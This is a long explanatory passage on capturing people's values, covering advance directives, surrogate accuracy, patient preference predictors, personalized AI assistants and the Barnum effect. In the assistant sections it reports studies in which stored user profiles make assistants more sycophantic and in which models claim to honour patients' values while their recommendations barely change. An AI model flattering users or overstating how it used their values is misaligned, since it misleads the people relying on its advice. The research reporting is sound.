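In a companion study, *Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions* (Coppola and colleagues, 2001), 24 primary care doctors predicted the wishes of 82 of their own older patients, and 17 emergency and critical care doctors did the same for patients they had never met. Without a directive, the hospital doctors were the least accurate of all. The scenario-based form made them significantly more accurate, and more confident, in some scenarios. Neither form helped the primary care doctors.

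This fits the idea that usable information depends on what the reader already knows. But the primary care doctors fit it less well, because they were less accurate than the families and so had something to learn. Perhaps they trusted their own knowledge of the patient more than the form.

The hospital doctors' gain is also weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only 17 of them and they improved in only some of the nine scenarios. They may also have learned what older patients usually want rather than what the particular patient wanted. A researcher could check this by giving some doctors another patient's directive. If that helped nearly as much, a sheet of survey results on older patients' wishes would help about as much as the patient's own directive.

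Clayton and colleagues list five other studies that linked planning or discussion to better understanding by surrogates. In one, with 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the pair had spoken in detail about end-of-life care. If surrogates who had never had such a talk were right 60% of the time, those who had would be right about 74% of the time. But families who talk in detail may understand each other better anyway, and two analyses of 2,750 couples or other pairs found no link between planning and fewer mistakes.

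The same review suggests that a form for relatives ought to record how important each value is to the patient. In a study of 267 pairs of patients with cognitive impairment and their relatives, the relatives generally knew which values were important to the patient but significantly underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values. Another study found that relatives underestimated how much patients cared about not being a burden, about social activities and about who helped with their care. Joan's sister knows that Joan puts her family first, but she might not know how much pain Joan would accept for another month with them.

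### One answer for many illnesses

Winter, Parks and Diamond (2010), in *Ask a different question, get a different answer*, tested how well people's general instructions predict their own specific treatment choices, without involving a surrogate. They telephoned 202 people aged 70 or over, asked them a standard living-will question, and then asked how strongly they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in six scenarios. Answers to the general question explained at most 23% of the variance in the specific preferences.

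That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the half more opposed to treatment on the living-will question has about a 66% chance of being in the half that wants less treatment in one scenario, compared with 50% by chance. The link was weaker in the other scenarios.

The best case was a severe stroke with coma. People asked a general question about life support probably picture someone who will never wake up, and their answer fits that case well. It is a weaker guide to what they would want with emphysema, or after a stroke like Joan's that leaves some hope. In the terms used for Joan's flats, the living wills record a single weight for "life support", but the preference depends on the illness and the likely result.

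Conversations with doctors can also leave out uncertain cases. *Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) describes a study in which experienced doctors discussed directives with patients who were over 65 or seriously ill. The median conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, and the patient spoke for 1.7 of them. The doctors described nearly hopeless cases and very hopeful ones, but mostly skipped the uncertain ones.

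### The case against living wills

Fagerlin and Schneider argued that public policy should stop promoting living wills. They say a policy of promoting them can work only if five conditions hold, and they find evidence against each.

| Condition | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|
| People write living wills | About 18% of Americans had one |
| They know what they will want | 201 older people chose a treatment 12% of the time when the description was negative and 30% when it was positive |
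| They can state it clearly | Asked what their living will says, people most often answer that they don't want to be "a vegetable" |
| The document reaches the decision-maker | Of 182 hospital patients with a living will, 16% had the form in their chart |
| The reader understands and follows it | Surrogates in Ditto and colleagues' trial predicted no better with it |

Losses compound across the steps. If each of the last four conditions held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 24% of people with a living will.

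Even a directive in the chart may have no effect, because someone has to decide that it applies. Fagerlin and Schneider cite research in which doctors and families consulted directives only once a patient seemed hopelessly ill, when further treatment looked pointless anyway. On the day before they died, patients with heart failure still had a median estimated 50% chance of living another six months. Their doctors would have had no reason to apply a directive that begins "If I am dying" until the last hours.

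Fagerlin and Schneider criticize value-based forms especially harshly. In their account, the first living wills were too vague, so reformers wrote detailed questionnaires, which patients could not fully understand. Reformers then turned to the "values history", a long statement of beliefs from which a reader should infer specific wishes. Fagerlin and Schneider dismiss these statements as platitudes and quote Justice Holmes: "General propositions do not decide concrete cases."

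A value statement can be specific, as Joan's one-in-twenty figure shows, though Fagerlin and Schneider are right about sentences like "She values honesty". Only one trial had tested whether surrogates predict better with a value-based form. The case against asking everyone to complete a living will is stronger than the case against writing one carefully. Fagerlin and Schneider make an exception for patients with strong, specific preferences whose crisis is close. For everyone else they recommend a power of attorney, for which the patient only has to choose a person.

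They give this advice, even though surrogates are often wrong, because a surrogate learns facts at the bedside that the patient couldn't have known in advance, including the actual illness and odds. Tests with imagined scenarios don't measure this advantage, since patient and surrogate read the same description. The tests also leave out the grief and exhaustion of a real decision, which probably make surrogates less accurate.

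### Preparing people to decide

Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning*, accept most of this criticism but draw a different conclusion. They think the mistake was to ask patients to decide in advance, and that planning should instead prepare patients and surrogates to make decisions with doctors when the time comes, using the directive as one piece of information.

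Advance directives fall short whether they state general values or give specific instructions. A wish for dignity or freedom from pain is too general to settle a treatment decision, while a specific instruction can be applied to a situation the patient didn't have in mind. For example, someone with lung cancer might refuse a ventilator while thinking of a slow death from the cancer, then have a sudden attack of heart failure that a few days on a ventilator could get them through. A doctor who took the refusal literally would withhold the ventilator, even though the patient could survive the heart failure.

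Sudore and Fried's method has three steps. First, the patient chooses a surrogate and makes sure that person agrees. Second, doctors help the patient express values by asking about outcomes, starting from illnesses the patient has lived through or seen in others. They ask what the patient would hope for in that situation, what would worry them most, and whether they would consider any condition worse than death. They return to these questions as the patient's health, and often their wishes, change. Third, the patient says how much freedom the surrogate has to depart from these wishes, and whether any decision is off limits.

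The last step adds information that neither values nor scenarios contain. Joan might write that her sister may overrule anything on the page except the instruction never to move Joan away from her family. Many patients seem to want this flexibility. In two large studies that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 71% and 78% of patients wanted their family and doctor to make the final decisions about resuscitation, rather than have their own preferences strictly followed.

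For those patients, a surrogate who chooses differently from the form hasn't necessarily failed. Sudore and Fried report that surrogates feel guilty when they can't honour a wish to die at home, usually because they can't provide the necessary care. Surrogates also find decisions harder when they have no idea what the patient wanted.

A directive can therefore be worth having even if it doesn't improve anyone's predictions. In Ditto and colleagues' trial, discussion made patients and their surrogates more comfortable and gave them a sense that the surrogate understood, provided the patient hadn't completed a directive before. Fagerlin and Schneider object that this confidence is false, since the surrogates' predictions didn't become more accurate. The objection is fair if the confidence stops a daughter from asking further questions, but less so if it only spares her years of doubt about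 a decision she had to make anyway.

There is also little evidence that preparation leads to better decisions. Sudore and Fried left that question to future research. A more recent review, summarized in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), found no evidence that advance care planning affects end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match the patient's goals.

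### Learning from a patient's other choices

A patient's choices about other treatments might be a better guide than their general values. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patient's choices between pairs of cancer treatments and asked it to predict the patient's other choices. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long term, limits on health, and cost. Given 28 choices, GPT-4 was correct about 70% of the time. In a separate test, it was correct 53% of the time after five choices and 64% after ten, compared with 50% for random guessing.

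It learned almost nothing from five choices, probably because a choice alone doesn't show which of several differences between the options mattered. A sentence of explanation from the patient might have been as informative as several more choices.

In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted which of two donor kidneys a patient would accept. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice, and seeing four more raised that only to 80.0%. Since it did so well after one choice, most of its accuracy probably came from preferences nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer.

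The researchers in both studies used synthetic patients generated from real patients' responses. In the kidney study, they drew each synthetic patient's preferences from a statistical model. Real people change their minds and use shortcuts, which such a model leaves out.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested language models on real people's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, and the models did worse. Seeing 20 of a person's own choices improved their predictions little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted the person's other decisions with 82.4% accuracy, or 76.1% when people could also say they were undecided. The language models therefore failed to extract information that the choices contained. Newer models may do better, but a hospital with a record of a person's choices could also skip the language model and fit the weights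 directly.

Thiha and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on people's answers to dilemmas about their care. It matched those people's choices 81.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for their own surrogates. Adding scenario choices and free text to value ratings improved accuracy by 15 points, which fits Howard and colleagues' finding that value ratings alone barely predict treatment choices.

The study had only 12 pairs, so these figures could change a great deal in a larger one. They match 49 and 33 correct answers out of 60, which would be five decisions for each person. If that is how the researchers counted, the 15-point gain is nine decisions, and reversing all five answers for one person would move the result by 8 points. The surrogates were also unusually inaccurate. Against the 68% in Shalowitz's review, the predictor's lead would shrink from 27 points to 14.

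The direction of the result is still plausible, because the predictor, like Coppola's hospital doctors, started as a stranger to the patient and benefited from concrete scenarios. Scenarios may also help patients work out what they want. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people each worked through five scenarios to train an AI agent to act as their proxy. They attributed 57 of their 75 decisions to details of the scenario, such as the chance of recovery, the loss of independence or the burden on the family. Nine of the 15 revised at least one preference they had already stated, so a form completed before the scenarios would have recorded the earlier versions.

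### Should software predict a patient's wishes?

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would survey many people about treatment and infer an incapacitated patient's wishes from the answers of similar people. Critics replied that this would treat a 68-year-old woman as typical of her age and sex, even when the prediction was right. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, now argue for a personalized version. They would further train a language model on a person's own emails, medical records, questionnaires or interviews to estimate what that person would choose.

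Earp and colleagues argue for a predictor of patients' preferences mostly because the alternatives are poor. Surrogates are often wrong, many find the decision agonizing, and some patients have no surrogate. Decades of effort have not persuaded most people to write a directive. A predictor that was only as accurate as relatives could still support a daughter who would otherwise feel that the decision was hers alone. Earp and colleagues want it to advise families and doctors, with people remaining responsible for the decision.

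They have not finished testing a prototype, but other researchers have built something similar. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It tested three models, based on demographics, information likely to be in medical records, or richer personal information. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. That may be little better than always giving the most common answer, depending on how many people wanted resuscitation. The study also covered only one decision, probably a more familiar one than whether to spend two weeks on a ventilator.

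NUS Medicine's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports a more hopeful figure of 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but this figure needs the same kind of baseline. Earp and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues' simulated people, and suggest that about 85% accuracy on medical questions would beat most surrogates. But Park and colleagues' 85% was accuracy divided by the consistency of people's own answers. The raw accuracy in the 2024 version of the study was about 69%, on questions that had little to do with medicine.

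In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that nobody needs a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) when a patient's messages and records contain evidence of what they would want, because the family can read that evidence. When they contain none, the model fills the gap from general patterns in its training, yet its answer looks just as personal. In both cases, training on the messages discards their date, their audience and whether the writer was joking.

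Her example is Alice, a crash victim who belonged for years to a church that forbids withdrawing life support. Alice recently told a close friend that she had begun to doubt the rule, but kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgment. A model trained on everything she wrote would tend to reproduce the view that appears most often. A person who saw the dates and recipients might well give more weight to her messages to the friend.

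Marchegiani therefore proposes a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with the date and source, sorted by whether they favour treatment. This is an advantage when the patient has said something definite, but the tool also exposes private messages, including other people's, more than a prediction does.

The dilemma is less clear-cut than it sounds, because evidence comes in degrees. Park and colleagues' interviews improved predictions even when the interviews neither stated nor clearly implied the answer. Many weak clues can together support a useful guess, even if no single quotation would. Marchegiani would answer that such a guess relies on what other people with those traits want, and so doesn't respect Alice's own values. Yet Marchegiani's sample search results list "My faith is a big part of who I am" as a reason to continue treatment, which also depends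 on an assumption about what religious people want.

Relatives in Ditto and colleagues' trial who read what the patient had written predicted the patient's choices no better than relatives who had not, which is a further problem for her tool. Dated quotations from private messages might work better than a form, but someone needs to test this. A prediction might also fail to help if relatives disregard it. Some of Earp and colleagues' critics worry about the opposite, that a distressed family will find a definite answer hard to resist.

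Some objections would remain even if the predictions were perfect. Marco Annoni argues that autonomy means taking part in a decision, so a correct guess about what Alice would choose isn't a choice by Alice. This seems right, but it applies equally to her sister's guess. The argument therefore supports preferring a directive that Alice wrote herself to anyone's guess, but it doesn't help in choosing between guessers.

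Earp and colleagues also accept that a predictor shouldn't always aim at the choice a person would actually have made. Someone with a morbid fear of needles might have refused an intravenous drug that served everything they cared about. Earp and colleagues would rather predict the treatment that fits the person's deeper values. That may well be the better aim, but it is much harder to test, because researchers can record the refusal on a questionnaire but have no comparable record of the deeper values.

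*Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor in clinical practice 18 years after the first proposal. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea, although surrogates wanted to decide how to use the prediction, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

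The case for a predictor is strongest when a patient has no family or friends to speak for them. The alternative is then an emergency doctor who has never met the patient. In Coppola's study, such doctors predicted patients' wishes least accurately without a directive, and they were the only readers whom a written form helped.

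## Giving a profile to an AI assistant that serves the person

If Joan had a stroke, her doctors would read her profile to work out what she would choose. An AI assistant could read the same profile while she is well and can make her own choices. Its job would be different, because she asks it for help to get a better answer than she would reach alone.

The assistant has to decide whether the profile is relevant to a request, how much it should change the answer, and whether to ask Joan before going ahead.

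### One request and three profiles

Suppose Joan's dishwasher breaks. A repair costs $220 and should last two years, while a new machine costs $450 and should last ten. She asks the assistant which to choose.

With no profile, the assistant would probably compare yearly costs, $110 for the repair and $45 for the new machine, and recommend the new machine.

If an assistant's prompt includes "She dislikes waste", the assistant has to guess what kind of waste Joan dislikes. Scrapping a machine that someone could fix is wasteful, but so is repairing it when that costs more than twice as much per year as replacing it. The assistant might well recommend the repair and add that this fits her values. Joan can't tell from that answer that the same sentence also supported replacing the machine.

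Now suppose the profile reads: "She hates throwing away usable things, and would pay up to about $50 a year extra to keep one in use. This does not apply to safety or medical care." The repair costs an extra $65 a year, so the assistant recommends the new machine and suggests offering the old one for parts. If the repair would last three years, the extra cost would be about $28 a year, and the assistant would recommend it. If the old machine had a dangerous electrical fault, the assistant would ignore her dislike of waste.

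The stated trade-off also helps the assistant decide what to ask and whom. It would ask the repairer how long the repair will last. If the extra cost came to $48 a year, it would ask Joan, because "about $50" is too rough to settle the choice. Asking is worthwhile when the expected loss, which is the chance of a mistake times its cost, outweighs the trouble of interrupting her. A one-in-five chance of a $30 mistake is an expected loss of $6, which may not justify a question, but the same chance of booking the wrong $900 flight is an expected loss of $180. Most of the studies below score a single reply, so they show little about when an assistant ought to ask.

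### What assistants store about their users

Companies usually personalize an assistant by adding text about the user to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this text comes from instructions the user has written or from a memory system that retrieves and summarizes earlier conversations. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement, now common, in which the software puts stored memory at the start of each new conversation.

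Some assistants draw on more than their conversations with a person. Google's Gemini can use the person's search history, and the Meta AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*).

People would rather state their preferences than have an assistant infer them. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people rate six ways of personalizing an assistant on a scale of 0 to 100. Methods that rely on stated preferences or ratings averaged 74, while methods that infer preferences from information such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. People found chat history useful but felt it gave them less control.

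### Acknowledging values without acting on them

An assistant can mention Joan's values in every answer and still give her the same advice it gives everyone else. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, looked for this in medical recommendations, using two cases based on records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

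Four models each received both cases in 13 versions, for a total of 104 trials. One version gave no preferences. Each of the other 12 added a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. The statements came in opposing pairs on six subjects, including risk, cost and the burden of treatment. In each trial, the model recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5.

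| Model | Aggressiveness with no stated values | Average shift after a statement | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 63% |

All four models reported acknowledging the patient's values every time. Basu describes the shifts as 3 to 7% of the largest possible, but they are 13 to 27% on the study's own index. The defaults of GPT-5.2 and Claude differ by 1.5 points, more than a patient's statement moved any model on average. A patient's treatment might therefore depend more on which model the clinic bought than on what the patient said.

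This study is small, and the models rated their own recommendations, so two models might rate the same advice differently. A small shift isn't always a fault, because someone with chest pain needs much the same tests whatever they value.

Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive to the patient's values in the heart case. Having it list those values before reasoning slightly reduced the average shift. Having it score each treatment against them moved one more statement out of eight in the expected direction, which could easily be chance. An assistant's own assurance that it is using Joan's profile is poor evidence, but Joan could check by replacing a sentence in the profile with its opposite and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

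### Picking out the part that matters

Giving an assistant the whole profile may work less well than giving it the relevant lines. Poole and Jahanbakhsh choose those lines with a simple calculation. A language model scores how relevant each of Schwartz's 19 values is to the request, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies this by how much the user cares about the value compared with their own average:

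$$s_v=u_v\times r_v$$

Suppose Joan asks whether to lend her brother money, and her scores are 1.2 for caring about people close to her, 0.9 for tradition, 0.4 for security and −0.8 for pleasure. If the relevance scores for these values are 1, 0, 1 and 0.5, in the same order, multiplying each pair gives 1.2, 0, 0.4 and −0.4. The prompt would have the assistant prioritize caring and security, and treat pleasure as less important. For a request with no relevant values, such as converting miles to kilometres, the prompt leaves her values out.

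Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this with 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and with invented dilemmas in which values conflict. A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated the resulting ranking of values with the user's own. Another model scored the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| What the assistant had | Match with the user's values | Quality of reasoning |
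|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Full profile of 19 values | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| The most relevant values | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| The most relevant values, with extra training for each value | 0.52 | 3.4 |

The relevant values alone scored higher than the full profile, also with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model. But human readers saw only a small difference: on a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the presence of the chosen values at 4.62 in the personalized answers and 4.44 in ordinary ones. The correlation measures only which values an answer expresses, and nobody asked the 152 people whether they would have wanted the advice.

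The assistant's answers matched users least well when those users cared most about power, achievement and wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models tend to give caring and cautious advice by default, so these users' profiles have to shift the answers further. If Joan's neighbour is openly ambitious, a page about him may change his assistant's answers less than Joan's page changes hers.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Personalized RewardBench* that raw information about a person can even do harm. They studied judging models, which developers use to score an assistant's answers during training. Each of their 2,830 questions came with a list of what the person asking wanted from the answer. A language model wrote one answer that met those wants and another that avoided them, and the judging models had to pick the one that met them.

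With no information about the person, the best judge picked the right answer in 72 to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. Guessing would give 50%, but the judge could do better because some of what people want is good advice for anyone. Human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general, so the pairs differed in more than personal fit.

Giving the judges up to ten of the person's earlier questions made them less accurate on average. Ma and colleagues then trained another model to turn those questions into a list of what the person probably wanted this time. With that list, the judges regained the lost accuracy and often did better than with no history. A judge given the list of what the person actually wanted was right 98 to 99% of the time, so the inferred lists evidently missed a lot.

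Training a judge to use information about people improved its accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with one model but reduced it in 10 of 15 with a smaller model. The safest conclusion is that a record should be turned into statements about the request at hand before a model uses it, and that this is hard to do well.

The format of those statements may matter too. Nolan, Balch and colleagues, in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, simulated 50 patients who needed urgent treatment decisions but couldn't make them. They wrote five value profiles for each patient, using numerical rankings, text questionnaires and free-text narratives. A language model then recommended what to do.

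Three experts scored the recommendations out of 5, with averages of 3.92 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. Scores were highest with short free-text narratives, perhaps because a narrative can include reasons and a ranking can't. But the patients were invented, so the experts could only compare each recommendation with the written profile. Their scores show how well the model used the text, not whether a narrative captures more of a real patient's values than a questionnaire does.

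### Using the profile where it doesn't belong

Over-personalization means applying something about the user in a situation that doesn't call for it. Yoon and colleagues measured this with ten invented users with style preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. Models wrote formal messages on their behalf to people like tax officials and lawyers. One letter addressed a bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard". Some preferences, such as bold type, were still suitable in these messages.

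| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied after an instruction to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 88% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% |

The instruction removed much of the problem and reduced the use of suitable preferences by no more than four points. Letting models reason before writing didn't help, because they then applied both suitable and unsuitable preferences more often. These models were among the best at the start of 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the test covered only clear-cut questions of style, such as whether to use an emoji in a letter to a lawyer, where a mistake is easy to notice. If Joan's assistant softened a complaint to her landlord because he is her cousin and she puts family first, she might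 miss it.

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, investigated why this happens, using smaller models whose internal workings they could inspect. Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when they asked it only whether each preference suited the message. But when they asked it to write the message, it still used the unsuitable preferences, and scored 9.4 out of 10 for how fully its text reflected them.

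To find the cause, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned towards applying a preference:

$$s=\log p(\text{apply})-\log p(\text{suppress})$$

The score $s$ rose when the prompt mentioned that the model would have to write an answer next. It rose for suitable and unsuitable preferences alike, so the model could still tell them apart about as well as before. Suppose the model is writing a letter to the tax office for Joan, who loves jokes. If $s$ is −1 for that preference, the model has a 27% chance of applying it. If $s$ rises by 2, the chance becomes 73%. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score to reverse the shift reduced the misuse of preferences and mostly preserved their proper use.

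A developer can also have the model write down which preferences apply before it answers. This reduced misuse in every model, but by very different amounts. On the formal messages, the score for reflecting unsuitable preferences fell from 9.5 to 3.1 for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 9.3 to 8.6 for the much smaller Ministral-3-8B. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* that a method based on reasoning about the user's intent fixed 80% of the bad cases they had seen in a large commercial assistant.

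### The same trait in every answer

An assistant can also apply a relevant trait far too strongly. Joan would drive twenty minutes to give away an old chair, but an assistant that exaggerated her dislike of waste might plan a two-hour trip to do the same, then bring up recycling when she asked about curtains.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, come closest to measuring this. They wrote 1,700 test questions for 20 users with long conversation histories, and compared models with and without memory systems. In one part, they asked several different questions about the same interest and measured how similar the answers were. For GPT-4o-mini, the average similarity rose from 0.28 without memory to between 0.37 and 0.46 with it. This evidence is indirect because answers can be similar without exaggerating anything. A better test would change "slightly dislikes waste" to "hates waste"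 and check whether the advice changes by a sensible amount.

Across the whole test, memory lowered scores by 26 to 61%. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a quarter of the questions test whether the model avoids needless personal references, and a model without memory has nothing personal to refer to. On questions unrelated to the user, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it.

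### Telling people what they want to hear

Joan's values should affect the assistant's advice about what suits her, but not what it tells her about facts or whether it points out that she has treated someone badly. Several researchers have found that stored information about a user increases sycophancy, which is unwarranted agreement or flattery.

Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 messages each. A model condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. To test for sycophancy, the researchers adapted ten stories from an internet forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and had models advise each student as if the story were the student's own. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the student had done anything wrong.

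| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the memory profile | Change with the full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | not significant | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, the short profile did far more harm than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalize may have mattered more than the profile's contents. If so, rewriting that instruction would help more than rewriting the profile. GPT 5.1's result shows that a model can have a profile without becoming noticeably more sycophantic.

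*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 14 models and invented users. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages meant to get a model to agree when it should have objected or added a qualification. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

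Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to how well the profile matched the message. The effect was also weaker, at 2.4 points, when a long conversation about maths, science and coding came between the profile and the message. The effect was no smaller when the user's claim had serious consequences, though that is when Joan would most need an assistant to disagree with her.

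The wording of a value may add to the problem. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn desirable qualities into instructions for grading answers. For "supportiveness", it wrote that good answers "validate their views". An assistant could likewise interpret "Joan values supportive friends" as a request to agree with her. "She wants to hear plainly when she is wrong, but not in front of her family" would be much harder to misread that way.

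### Do people prefer an assistant that knows them?

In 2023, 1,500 people in a study by Kirk and colleagues described their values and how they wanted an AI to behave, and rated chatbot replies. Two years later, 530 of them returned to compare four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. One was the standard model, one had a written description of the person in its prompt, and two had extra training on the 2023 ratings.

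| Version | Share of first replies people liked best | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with an adjustment for each person | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 355 characters |
| Standard model | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Model with a written description | 17.7% | 262 characters |

Giving the assistant the written description made people like it less. Outdated information probably wasn't the cause, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about AI behaviour still reflected their preferences. Much of the result is explained by the assistant giving shorter replies when it had the description. People tended to choose longer replies, and the description no longer significantly reduced how often they chose the assistant's replies after the researchers allowed for length.

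The kind of description may also have mattered. Versions given only demographics averaged 52 out of 100, while those also given a summary of the person's stated preferences and past conversations averaged 59, about the same as the standard model. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless call the differences between versions minimal. They used fairly small models and expect written descriptions to work better with leading ones.

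Adjusting the trained model to each person added only about 1.5 points out of 100 to its rating. Most of the improvement came from learning what people in general like.

Many researchers test personalization on simulated users instead of real people, so Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from a profile. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they put the four versions in the same overall order as the real people, but they picked the individual's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Even when GPT-4o read the person's real conversations, it was right only 40% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also strongly favoured whichever version came first in their prompt. A company could use simulated users to choose a model for everyone, but not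 to check whether Joan's profile helps her.

Real people's ratings have a different weakness. Among replies of similar length, people gave higher ratings to more specific ones, but also to more sycophantic ones. The versions trained on ratings were more sycophantic than the others. If Joan's assistant learned from how much she liked each reply, it would gradually learn to agree with her. Asking her a month later whether she was glad she took its advice would take longer, but her answer would depend less on how pleasant the conversation was.

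## Checking a profile with its subject and keeping it up to date

The quickest way to check Joan's profile is to show it to her and ask whether it sounds like her. But people also say yes to profiles that contain nothing specific to them.

### Why "does this sound like you?" is a weak test

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes an experiment in which 39 students in Forer's introductory psychology class filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, Forer gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same thirteen sentences, most of them taken from a newsstand astrology book. The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.3.

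The students were right to accept the sentences they did. The average student accepted about ten of the thirteen, and 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, which is probably true of nearly everyone. But a reader couldn't have used the sketch to tell one student from another, so it held no usable information about any of them. Forer argued that people hardly differ in which traits they have, but do differ in how strong each trait is compared with their other traits and with other people. "She values honesty" is the same kind of sentence as Forer's "Security is one of your major goals in life", which 28 students accepted.

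Forer concluded that overall judgments mislead more than judgments of single statements. The student most critical of the sketch accepted only five of its sentences and rated it 2, yet gave the questionnaire behind it a 4. Joan should therefore at least go through her profile line by line.

People tend to accept vague, general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed several dozen studies and found that people rated a vague sketch as more accurate when they were told it was written specifically for them, and when it was flattering. It made little difference whether the sketch supposedly came from a computer or a psychologist. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students took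 a fake online test. 85% rated its effectiveness above neutral, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work. *Super-intelligence or Superstition* (2024) found that people were generally convinced by made-up predictions of their behaviour, whether the supposed source was an AI, astrology or a personality test. A polite, favourable profile from a language model has most of the features that produce the effect.

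Dickson and Kelly object to calling people gullible for accepting vague descriptions, because the sentences do fit and the person has nothing to compare them with. In one experiment they describe, students rated accuracy and individuality separately, and judged the vague sketch more accurate than their real test results but less individual. So Joan can probably spot an empty sentence if someone asks her the right question, such as "Would this be just as true of your sister?"

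A profile can also change the person who reads it. Dickson and Kelly report a study in which people read an astrological description of themselves as high or low in dominance and love of change. Those who read the "high" version then rated themselves higher on both traits. Anyone testing Joan's profile against her decisions should therefore collect those decisions before she reads it.

### Picking out one's own profile

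A line-up supplies the missing comparison. Joan gets her own profile and several others without names, and has to say which is hers. When 64 psychology students tried this with three sets of results from a long personality questionnaire, 58% chose their own, compared with 33% by luck. If some students truly recognized theirs and the rest guessed, the share who recognized it was

$$\frac{58-33}{100-33}\approx 37\%.$$

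That figure is discouraging for a detailed, professionally designed questionnaire. People can struggle even to tell their own profile from its exact opposite. Dickson and Kelly describe experiments in which students chose between their real results and an inverted version. Senior and graduate students reliably picked the real results, but second-year students did so only in the second of two experiments.

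To be good decoys, the other profiles should come from the same writer and describe women of about Joan's age and background. The organizer should also remove details such as Joan's job as a bookkeeper, or she will recognize her profile by those details rather than by the values it describes.

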